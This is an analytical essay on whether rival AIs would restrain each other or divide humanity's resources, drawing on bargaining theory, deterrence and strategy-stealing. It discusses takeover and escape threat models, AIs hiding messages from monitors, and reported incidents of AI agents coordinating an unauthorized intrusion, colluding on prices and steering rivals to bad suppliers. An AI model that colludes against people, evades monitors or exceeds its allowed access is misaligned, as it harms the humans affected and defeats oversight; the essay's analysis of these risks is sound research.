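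Having more rivals does much less to deter an attack when they are alike. If all four run the same software, one flaw could give A access to all of them. A's chance of beating everyone then goes back up to 60%, and an attack worth 60 looks far better than a peace worth 20.

### Sabotage before the finish

On his blog Continuations, Wenger writes that the Soviet Union got the bomb early because spies passed it American secrets, and that a nuclear attack became suicidal for both sides only after that. He concludes that several AIs should be strong enough to threaten each other. But the period before rivals can threaten each other can be dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program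 in the early 1960s.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence between governments called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to build an AI that would give it lasting dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks that spoil the training and at worst by bombing the data centers. The rivals have a motive to do this because a superintelligence would leave them at the mercy of its owner or, if no one could control it, threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because data centers are easy to damage.

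This scheme has to stop a project before it finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Rivals must notice the project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list both tasks among the "wicked" problems that have no clean technical solution. They recommend that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, allow some inspection of data centers, and build them far from cities.

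The scheme is harder to apply to the AIs themselves, because a government's data center stays in one place, while agent A could keep copies of itself on thousands of rented computers. Inspection also conflicts with the restraint that Wenger hopes for. An outside observer could not tell whether an AI was hiding out of fear of an attack or while preparing one.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is mainly concerned with the second possibility. It imagines a world in which many people own AIs that obey orders and can improve themselves. Sooner or later, someone tells an AI to hide, build its own factories, perhaps underground, and develop a weapon that the others can't stop. Whoever strikes first probably wins. The nuclear standoff has held so far, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The post expects a handful of governments with such AIs to survive for a while, but not indefinitely.

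There is a serious objection to relying on a large number of AIs to restrain one another. More rivals mean more opponents for any attacker to beat, but also more chances that one of them finds a way to beat everyone. If each AI has an independent 1% chance per year of finding a way, the chance of disaster reaches 63% within 20 years with five AIs, and within one year with a hundred.

### Head starts

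Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model has two AIs, one of which becomes able to act before the other. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an AI with no defense in place. The leader can strike once it has prepared an attack. The second AI is safe once it has caught up and prepared a defense. The leader therefore ends up alone if:

attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose agent A is 60 days ahead, an attack takes 6 days to prepare, and a defense takes 3. A wins because its attack is ready on day 6 and B won't be safe until day 63. If A is only 15 days ahead and an attack takes 30 days, B is safe by day 18 and both survive. The speed at which AIs improve does not appear in the formula because the model assumes that both take equally long to become able to act. Speed matters only if it changes the lag, for instance if capability comes in jumps that put the first AI to make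 one far ahead.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time. They consider someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defenses that take days, and a defense about twice as quick as an attack. With the odds they assign to this view, the chance that one AI ends up alone is at least 92%.

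Much of that figure comes from assuming that attacks take days. If one AI is three months behind the other, a defense takes six months and an attack takes a year, both survive. Disabling a capable rival for good, including every hidden copy, might well take a year. *Could a company overpower nations* describes what could happen if the lead is too long for anyone to catch up. If Anthropic's model Claude were far ahead of every other AI, people might have to depend on Claude itself for protection against it.

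The leader may also not know that it is ahead. An AI that wrongly thinks it is ahead and prepares an attack will have no defense when the real leader strikes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect uncertain AIs to defend first. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams were more careful when they knew no one's capability, including their own, which is a similar reason to keep rivals uninformed.

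### Is attack easier than defense?

Cyberattacks are one likely way for AIs to fight. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
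| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

When attacker and defender both search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the search is nearly complete, more effort helps the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this pattern from earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. The pattern gives some hope that very capable AIs could secure their own systems against each other.

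But flaws aren't always fixed once they're found. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and water systems can run for years on software with known flaws, because operators can't switch the system off or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Chrome, which Google updates often, is much harder to attack. They think attackers have the advantage in biology too, since a virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure.

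So the AIs could be safe from one another while the residents remain vulnerable. Agent B can update its servers within an hour, but the town's water plant may still be running a program from 2009, and a software update can't protect the residents' lungs.

### How many AIs have to be friendly?

Suppose five AIs each have an independent 30% chance of being aligned with the residents. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% for a single AI. The chance that a majority is aligned is only 16%, and the chance that all five are aligned is 0.2%.

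Whether five AIs are better than one therefore depends on how many aligned ones the residents need. If defense is easy enough that one aligned AI can protect them from the other four, five AIs are far better. If the AIs settle conflicts by strength and are about equally strong, the residents need a majority to be aligned and are better off with a single AI. If any misaligned AI can release a virus that nobody can stop, the residents need all five to be aligned, and having five is nearly hopeless.

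Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that only 10% of AIs turn out aligned. They would rather have a large population in which about a tenth of the AIs are aligned than a 10% chance that the only AI is. They add that people could do well with an aligned minority if it reaches some critical mass. The size of that critical mass matters even more as the number of AIs grows, because the aligned share becomes more predictable. With 100 independent AIs, each with a 30% chance of being aligned, it is practically certain that at least ten will be aligned and that most won't. That is good for people if they need ten aligned AIs and terrible if they need fifty-one.

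The blogger xuenay (2016) pointed out that having more AI projects makes it more likely that at least one will fail to contain its AI.

The AIs' chances aren't really independent, though. A flaw in the data or methods that developers share could appear in every model. Suppose that half the time all five AIs are aligned or misaligned together, and the other half of the time their chances are independent:

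| What the residents need | Independent | Same fate half the time | Always the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned AI | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| A majority aligned | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| All five aligned | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

Shared methods hurt the residents when one friendly AI would be enough, and help when most or all of the AIs must be friendly. If the AIs are always either all friendly or all unfriendly, having five is no better or worse than having one, at least for alignment.

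AIs may also be partly aligned. Suppose the five AIs would have to give up 1 unit of resources in total to leave the residents a livable part of the valley, and each values the residents' survival at 0.5 units. No AI would give up the whole unit alone, but each would gain if all five contributed 0.2. Similar training could help by giving all the AIs the same weak concern for people. They would still have to agree on who contributes, and a weak concern wouldn't save the residents if their land was worth much more to the AIs.

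### Informers

Even a friendly AI too weak to defeat the others could warn people about them. Brin's plan to reward AIs that expose misconduct would give unfriendly AIs a reason to report it too.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. A page in its online supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, compares plans like Brin's to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children pay informers from a chest of treasure, but this lasts only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

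The supplement also questions whether the monitors would work. A monitoring AI must be clever enough to detect deception by the AIs it watches, but not so clever that people have to worry about it too. People who caught an AI cheating would also need to know how to respond. Misaligned AIs would have the strongest motive to cheat if people were using AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, since success would end their hopes of controlling anything. As evidence that AIs could collude, the supplement cites models that can already send each other hidden messages, even when developers trained them separately, which shows that they could hide a plot but not that they would want to.

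The comparison with the sociopaths is persuasive once AIs can take what people are offering them. It is weaker before then, while people still control the electricity and can replace an AI that misbehaves. A larger group also has more trouble keeping a plot secret, because every member has to keep quiet. One aligned AI is enough to expose a plot if it learns of the plot and people believe it. In the earlier example, there was an 83% chance that at least one of five AIs was aligned, but that chance could fall to 30% if the AIs share flaws.

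### Copying the other side's strategy

Friendly AIs that outnumber their rivals may be able to protect people by copying the rivals' strategies. Jessica Taylor proves a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, where players compete for shares of a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose people and their loyal AIs control 99 of 100 players, and a misaligned AI controls the last one. If each of the 99 uses the misaligned AI's strategy, making any random choices separately, every player gets 1% on average, so the people keep 99% of the total.

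For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. Four AIs out of five can secure four-fifths. Three out of five can be sure of only half, and a commenter on Taylor's post reported that in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players can secure no more than half.

A minority isn't guaranteed any share. In a game where every player picks a number and those who pick the most popular one split the prize, a majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes almost everything, because the others can only guess. One friendly AI among five might therefore end up with much less than a fifth of the valley.

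Taylor's proof assumes that the majority knows how the other side plays and can adapt that strategy to its own circumstances. But if agent A's strategy is to build on the best site by the river, nobody else can use that site.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied the idea to the long-run future. The assumption is that for any way a misaligned AI could gain influence, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable way to gain about as much. He means flexible influence, which is useful for many different goals. Instrumental convergence helps people here, since they could acquire land, money and computers now and decide later what to do with them. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and regards making it true as a research goal, but he didn't claim that it is true.

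The assumption requires AIs that serve people to be as capable as the others, so it weakens if supervision slows those AIs down. It also fails when one side can do something the other can't copy. People need air, food and water within narrow limits. An AI with 1% of the world's resources might release an engineered virus, and the people with the other 99% couldn't do the same to the AI, which could restore itself from a clean copy.

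This makes threats one-sided too. Suppose agent A threatens to poison the lake unless the council gives it the new power plant. The residents value the plant at 10 and the lake at 100. If they think A is 20% likely to carry out the threat, they expect to lose 20 by refusing, so they give in. They could threaten A's machines in return, but A would lose much less, because it can build more. People might do better by committing in advance never to give in, if they could convince A that they meant it.

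An AI could also persuade people to give up their influence, while no argument would make agent A stop wanting product A. Christiano worries about people handing their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If the AI has kept its existence secret, people won't know there is a strategy to copy.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai added that people make mistakes about what they want, and an AI that defers to them will act on those mistakes. People may also not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that people don't need to choose the strategy. Someone can tell an AI to make money and keep its owner in control of it, without telling it to start a car company.

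Dai and Christiano also discussed people who care less about the distant future than AIs do, and so put less of their wealth into influencing it. Christiano considers this a one-time loss, but Dai thinks it could still deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

The assumption holds up better between agents A and B. Neither needs air or drinking water, and each can keep clean copies of itself and imitate the other's inventions. Imitation could therefore keep the AIs evenly matched even if people fall far behind both.

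### Protecting the balance and protecting people

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to the hope, expressed in the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post warns that AIs could check one another in this way and still act as an unchecked government toward people.

Nuclear deterrence probably helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly, but it did not prevent the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the two backed opposing sides and millions of people died. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise warn that people could become civilian casualties if AIs fought each other for years without a winner. Even a strike that preserves the balance of power between AIs could hurt people. If one AI stops another's bid for dominance by destroying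 its power plant, the homes supplied by that plant lose electricity too.

AIs might still protect people's property as part of a general rule against theft. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, rejects this idea, arguing that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours. People don't expect a farmer who takes eggs from his hens to rob his neighbors. AIs may also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, so they wouldn't need to judge a partner by how it treats humans. They might even agree to divide resources among themselves instead of restraining each other.

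The opposing argument is that agents who are strong now may become weak later. Societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. Similarly, Agent A might want a rule that protects the weak if it expects newer AIs to overtake it. But that is a reason for the rule to cover outdated AIs, and the AIs would have to choose to extend it to people.

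Agent B doesn't need such a rule to respond when A builds a weapon that could disable B's servers, because B's own survival is at stake. If A builds a weapon that harms only people and animals, B has much less reason to intervene. B might object to A keeping all the land the residents leave behind, but A could settle that objection by offering B half.

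## Whether rival AIs would fight or make a deal

Agent A might offer agent B half of the residents' land because both would lose more by fighting over it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory of war on this point. War destroys things the two sides could have kept, so both would do better to agree on roughly the outcome they expect from a war and share what fighting would have destroyed. Fearon argued that an explanation of war between rational opponents must therefore show what stopped them from making a better deal, not just that each side might gain from fighting.

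Suppose A and B dispute 100 fields, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war would cost each the equivalent of 20 fields. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 fields to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30. If A were stronger, with an 80% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 60 fields, and B would accept any split that left it something. The range of possible deals is 40 fields wide in both cases because its width is the sum of the two sides' costs.

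The argument for a deal assumes that neither side likes to gamble. An AI that had no use for fewer than 80 fields would turn down 50 for an even chance of winning them all. Fearon thought few heads of state had ever reasoned this way, but an AI's goals could be stranger than theirs.

### When the two sides can't agree on the odds

Fearon argues that deals fail because each side hides what it knows, because neither can trust the other to keep its word, or because the thing in dispute cannot be divided. He finds the last reason the least convincing.

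If A and B were both certain of winning, each would expect 80 from a war, and no split of 100 fields could satisfy both. With these costs, no deal is possible once the AIs' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

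Rivals who agree on the odds can still end up at war if one doesn't know how much a war would hurt the other. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B the equivalent of 40 fields and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 10. A can safely demand 59 fields, because B would accept the other 41 in either case. If A demands 89, B will accept only if war would cost it 40. War is worth 30 fields to A, so the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 89 + 0.4 × 30, or about 65. A therefore prefers it to the safe 59, despite the 40% chance of war. Asking B wouldn't help, because B would claim that war costs it little whether or not that was true.

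AIs might be able to prove claims that people can only assert. A and B could build a program together, run it on a computer that both had checked, and let it read both sides' plans. It would report only the odds of victory and erase everything else, which no human negotiator could do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives reasons to doubt that anyone could estimate those odds well. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of winning a war, nobody can read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and there are no past AI wars to learn from. Goldstein is writing about a war between AIs and people, but two AIs planning to fight each other would face the same problems.

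### Promises that would stop being worth keeping

Suppose the 100 fields yield a harvest every year for five years. The AIs are evenly matched now, but A's chance of winning a war will rise to 90% next year. Sharing every harvest equally would give each AI 250, while fighting now for all five would give each an expected 250 − 20 = 230. But once A is stronger, B could expect only 40 − 20 = 20 from a war over the remaining four harvests, so A could keep nearly all of them. Even if A gives up the whole first harvest, B can count on only about 120. B therefore attacks now, although both AIs know the odds and would prefer to share equally.

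A surprise attack creates a similar problem. If the side that strikes first wins 65% of the time, each AI needs at least 45 fields to prefer peace to attacking, so the possible deals shrink to those that give each side between 45 and 55. If the side that strikes first wins 80% of the time, each needs at least 60, and no deal is possible because there are only 100 fields.

If A and B were simple programs, they could exchange code. Each could be written to keep the peace if the other's code is identical to its own and to attack otherwise. Neither would then gain by changing its code, because any change would provoke an attack. Researchers have designed programs that cooperate even with programs unlike themselves, provided they can prove that the other side will cooperate too. Modern AIs are much harder to check, because their behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet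 tell from those numbers whether a model would keep a promise it could gain by breaking. Each side would also need to know that the model it inspected was the one running.

Copies of one model might keep the peace without inspection, because each could expect the other to reason as it does. Suppose copy A gets 50 if both it and copy B hold back, 60 if only A strikes, nothing if only B strikes, and 30 if both do. A does better by striking, whatever B does. But suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 50*q* and striking is worth 30*q* + 60(1 − *q*), so A holds back if *q* is above 75%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since A's choice doesn't cause B's. AIs from different developers also might not be similar enough for it to apply.

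The AIs could toss a coin to settle some disputes over things they can't divide. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. If A and B want the same riverside site, worth 100 to each, each can expect 50 from a coin toss and only 30 from a war. But the loser of the toss gets nothing, and could then expect 30 from fighting. Powell (2006) therefore argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. AIs that could bind themselves to accept the result of the toss would solve this problem too.

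*War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. AIs that reduced these obstacles to a deal without removing them might still go to war through bad luck.

### A successor with two goals

A and B could avoid having to trust each other's promises by replacing themselves with one AI. They would design the successor together, check it, and hand over their resources in small alternating steps so that neither risked much at a time. Its goal would be a weighted sum of theirs:

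successor's goal = *w* × (value to A) + (1 − *w*) × (value to B)

The weight *w* would depend on how well each side could have done without a deal. The successor would have no reason to break the deal, because carrying out the deal would be its final goal.

If every field is worth as much as the last and *w* is 0.6, the formula has the successor give all 100 fields to product A, because a field always counts for more there. The AI that wants product B would never agree to the formula without a guaranteed minimum. If each extra field is worth less than the last, so that a share's value is the square root of its number of fields, the same weights give A 69 fields and B 31.

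AIs that disagree about the future could do better if the weights on their goals can change. Critch showed in 2017 that an efficient deal between such agents shifts weight toward whichever predicts events better. Suppose A gives a new reactor design an 80% chance of working, B gives it 20%, and they start with equal weights. A's weight would rise to 0.8 if the reactor worked and fall to 0.2 if it failed. Both would accept this bet because each expects to win it.

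A merger would replace several AIs with a single one, without a war. The merged AI would give the residents some weight only if A or B cared about them or someone had the leverage to insist on it.

### Dividing what the residents hold

Fearon's argument implies only that some deal would give each party a little more than it could get by fighting. Suppose A and B hold 35 fields each and the residents hold 30. If the AIs fight for the whole valley, each can still expect 30. If they leave things as they are, each keeps 35. If they seize the residents' land together, split it evenly, and each lose the equivalent of 2 fields in the process, each ends up with 48. The AIs have good reason not to fight each other, and they can gain more from peace by dividing the residents' fields.

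The AIs don't need to trust each other much to do this, because they can take the fields two at a time, one each, and stop if either cheats. Neither gets ahead by more than a field, so the balance between them barely changes. The residents can prevent the seizure by imposing a loss of more than 15 on each AI, or by giving one AI more for protecting them than it would gain from the other's offer.

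### The partitions of Poland

Prussia fought Austria in the Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763, and Russia also fought Prussia for most of it. By the early 1770s, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed at how much Russia might gain. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers took land from Poland instead. In 1772 Poland lost about 30% of its territory and about a third of its people.

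Fearon describes the custom behind such bargains. When one state gained territory, the others expected it to allow them compensating gains, so that they would have less reason to attack it before it grew stronger. Compensation solved the problem that led B to attack in the five-harvest example, and in this case the territory came from Poland.

Poland's alliance with one of the rival powers didn't save it. In 1790 Prussia promised to help defend Poland, but it stayed out when Russia invaded in 1792, and the next year it joined Russia in a second partition. A third partition in 1795 removed Poland from the map for 123 years. Prussia, Russia and Austria remained rivals, but they didn't go to war with one another over the partitions.

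Rivals don't always agree on a division. In 1853 Tsar Nicholas I sounded out Britain about what should happen to Ottoman lands if the empire collapsed. Britain declined to make a deal, and within about a year it was fighting alongside France and the Ottomans against Russia. One difficulty was the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, because whoever controlled them would gain a large advantage that was hard to offset. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

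The residents may therefore be safer if their land includes something neither AI could let the other have, such as a dam that controls the valley's power, than if they own only ordinary fields, which the AIs could easily divide.

### How much coordination a deal would take

Those who doubt that AIs will unite against people argue that AIs' ability to coordinate will improve gradually, so people will probably hand over control while AIs are only somewhat better at coordinating than humans. Today's AIs can't merge. Competing developers build them and adapt them in different ways, and two copies of one model may each aim to make a different factory succeed. If AIs did begin to form a single bloc, people would have time to notice and respond.

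This is a strong objection to the idea that a joint successor will arrive soon, but a much weaker one to a partition, which three courts that distrusted one another managed with eighteenth-century diplomacy. People might also notice a partition only after it had begun. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a future in which AIs run factories, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. He thinks that if they all wanted to disempower people, they would probably succeed. He expects AIs to have this collective ability even in futures that go well, so safety would depend on their not wanting to use it.

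Goldstein argues that AIs and people would find it especially hard to make binding deals. If AIs keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps, people can't trust them to honor terms that reflect today's balance of power. Some compromises would also change that balance, because an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker and one allowed to improve itself becomes stronger. Limits on war also tend to rely on symmetry, since each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return.

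If Goldstein is right about why people and AIs would struggle to make deals, rival AIs may find it easier to bargain with each other than with people. Both would have data centers to protect, and if they improved at about the same rate, neither would have to fear the other's growth. A sudden jump by one of them would bring that fear back. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, which would make deals between people and AIs easier to keep. The cap would have mixed results for people, because it would also steady the balance between AIs, and rivals that don't fear each other can more easily agree to divide people's resources. He also suggests building AIs with a range of designs, so that they would find it harder to act together.

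### Buying land instead of taking it

Even AIs that could seize the residents' land might prefer to buy it, because force is wasteful and risky, and a rich AI can get most of what it wants through contracts. Weak people are easy to defeat, but there may be little point in doing so because they pose little threat.

Whether A buys or seizes land depends on the cost of each. Suppose A could buy 15 fields from the residents for goods that cost it 5 to make, or seize them at a cost of 2. Buying is better for A only if seizure would cause it further losses of more than 3. For example, B might conclude that A doesn't respect property and prepare for war. If each AI would have 50 without a war and 30 after one, a 15-percentage-point rise in the chance of war would give A an expected loss of 3, so A should buy if seizure would raise the chance by more than that.

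But if A and B have agreed to the seizure beforehand, B has no reason to be alarmed. Seizure also gets easier as the gap in strength grows. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, because bargaining models don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills. Lawful trade is therefore most likely to protect the residents while they can still make seizure difficult, or while the AIs disagree about who would get what.

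Trade wouldn't necessarily leave the residents secure either. If they sold all 30 fields, they would have the goods but no land, and their safety would depend on laws that the AIs had less and less reason to maintain.

### How AI agents have cooperated so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

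The agents divided up the work without anyone telling them to. One became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. The researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they warn that those tools are often unreliable.

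This is weak evidence about rivals. One company ran all the agents, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%. The agents also had little to fight over, because many were stuck on similar problems and one agent's success didn't come at another's expense. The incident shows that AI agents can organize in large numbers when their interests align, but it doesn't test whether they would keep a bargain that one of them could gain by breaking.

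Experiments with competing sellers come closer to that test. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had AI agents set the prices of competing products over many rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they couldn't message each other. In the standard version of this market, the competitive price, where each of two sellers does the best it can against the other's price, is about 47% above cost. A single owner of both products would charge about 93% above cost. Pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above it they went, and they kept prices up partly to avoid starting a price war.

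In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported a more open case. Agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, persuaded its three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself.

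The vending machine agents therefore cooperated against their customers while still trying to beat each other. The experiment was a simulation with small stakes, and one model's behavior under such blunt instructions may not be typical. Price-fixing is also easier to sustain than a division of land, because a seller that gets cheated can cut its own price the next day, while an AI that loses its power plants to a surprise attack may be unable to retaliate.

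## Humans as kingmakers between rival AIs

Agents A and B can divide the valley between them only if neither gets a better offer from the residents. When the AIs are evenly matched, the residents may have a lot to offer, because they could be kingmakers, too weak to win themselves but able to decide which AI does.

Suppose agent A holds 48 of the valley's 100 units of power, agent B holds 47 and the residents hold 5. Any group with more than half the units can overrule the rest and take a prize worth 100. A and B together have 95 units, A and the residents have 53, and B and the residents have 52. Any two of the three can therefore win together, but none can win alone, so each AI needs a partner as much as the residents do.

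The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, measures each party's bargaining strength. It is the average amount a party adds to a group's winnings when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Here the second party to join always completes a majority and so adds the whole 100. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 33.3, even though the residents hold only a twentieth of the power.

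The residents can lose all of it in two ways. If A takes 3 units from B, A holds 51 and wins alone, so the residents add nothing to any group. A and B can also commit to each other and act as one party with 95 units. Each AI can then expect 50 instead of 33.3, so both have a reason to commit.

A can gain a majority even if both AIs grow at the same rate. If both double in size while the residents' holdings stay the same, the three parties hold 96, 94 and 5 units, and any two of them still form a majority. If both AIs grow tenfold instead, they hold 480 and 470 units. A is then 10 units ahead of B, so it wins even if the residents add their 5 units to B's. The residents are kingmakers only while they hold more than the gap between the AIs.

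The residents also have to live with the AI they help win. If they help A defeat B, and A absorbs B's units, A ends up with 95 and no longer needs their help. The residents would do better to help whichever AI is losing, and only until the two are level again.

The example also assumes that the stronger side always wins. In Tullock's contest, where extra effort only improves the odds, A wins 53% of the time with the residents' help and 48% of the time if they help B. Their choice is then worth only 5 to A, about what we would expect for a party with 5 units.

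### What people could offer

The residents' 5 units have to consist of something that the AIs want or fear.

| What people offer | Why an AI might want it | What would end the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | People build and repair the power plants | Machines do the same work more cheaply |
| Legal authority | People own property, sign contracts and judge disputes | Courts can't enforce a ruling against an AI |
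| Land | Nobody can make more of it | An AI can take it without paying a price for doing so |
| Chip factories | An AI needs new chips to grow and to replace old ones | AIs can build and run the whole supply chain |
| Consent | People who accept an AI don't sabotage it or switch it off | The damage people can do is small beside what the AI produces |

Nobody can put dates on the last column. Labor will probably lose its value gradually, one job at a time, while chip factories could matter until AIs can replace the last specialized machine in the chain. Land keeps its value indefinitely, but that gives an AI a reason to seize it as well as to pay for it. Legal authority depends on the other items, since a court needs someone who can carry out its orders.

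*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, AI takes over every task that growth depends on. People may keep some other tasks, but their wages settle at the value of the computing power that could replace them, and labor's share of national income approaches zero. Wages in the model stay positive and could exceed today's. Fortune (2026) therefore distinguishes surviving automation from sharing in the growth that follows. Even a well-paid worker in such an economy would have almost no bargaining power, because her employer would lose little if she quit.

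In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates the most that an AI with no concern for people would give them in exchange for their help. If the AI could produce 70% as much without people, it would give up at most 30% of its resources to keep them working, or 5% if it could produce 95% as much. People who need 10% to live as well as they did before AI would have enough in the first case but not in the second. If they could also destroy 8% of the AI's output in the second case, it would give up as much as 13%, which would be enough.

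Rival AIs would bid people's share up toward this limit but not past it, because a buyer won't pay more for what people supply than it is worth to that buyer. But the rivals in this part of Mohseni's model want people only for production. A kingmaker can also sell help against the other AI. Agent A might need nothing that the residents make and still pay well for 5 units of power that would defeat agent B.

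Mohseni adds that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. If several similar towns could each supply what A needs, they would undercut one another until none gained much from the deal. The owners of the only chip factory could prosper long after everyone else had lost their bargaining power. AIs could also gain leverage this way, since copies of one model, or AIs run by one company, might bargain as a single buyer.

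### Four ways to restrain a stronger AI

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips, cares nothing about people, and needs zinc that people own. He then takes away people's advantages one at a time. The numbers below are invented to fit his model.

At first, governments can punish the AI. Stealing the zinc is worth 10 to the AI if it goes unpunished, buying the zinc is worth 1, and stealing and being punished leaves it 5 worse off. The AI buys if it expects punishment. If people lose 8 from a theft and 3 from punishing it, they will punish it. If they lose only 2 from the theft, they won't, and the AI will steal. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

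In the second stage, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the areas around it. If the AI takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay. With patience γ, it skims if:

γ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gains by taking everything once, T is what it gains in each period by skimming, and s is what it gains in each period after people have moved to the rival. If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI skims whenever γ is at least one half. People's threat to leave is credible only if the rival would take less from them.

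Thompson next considers a single AI with no rivals. If it expects to rule for a long time, it still has a reason not to take everything, because people who can't keep anything stop producing. He borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the output of the people he taxes. The condition is the same as for skimming, except that future takings fall because people have stopped working. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan, and he warns that designing them to care only about the short term could backfire. He accepts, though, that the AI at this stage of the argument could be a rational slave owner.

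In the last stage, the AI has only one chance to steal. People protect themselves by making only as much zinc as they need to live. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. If the trade is worth 5 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 4, it pays in advance as long as it values the next period at least 0.8 times as much as this one. Otherwise it ignores them and they stay poor. Thompson based this stage on Peter Leeson's research into how traders dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

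The AI therefore takes everything only if people can't credibly punish it, they can't leave, and it is too impatient to care about what it will lose later.

Rivalry helps with the second condition by giving people somewhere to go, but it makes the third more likely by giving each AI less reason to wait. If skimming brought the AI 3 instead of 6, it would need a γ of at least 0.875 to hold back. As in the shared fishery, the risk of being replaced makes even a patient AI act impatiently. A 15% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival would lower its γ to 0.85, so it would take everything now.

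Moving is much harder for a farmer than for a customer who can cancel one AI service and sign up for another. Farmers who leave agent A's half of the valley have to leave their fields behind, and A might want them to leave. Agent B would also have to let them in. Thompson notes that people lose the option to leave if the AIs collude, and A and B could collude simply by agreeing to turn back anyone who crosses the line between them.

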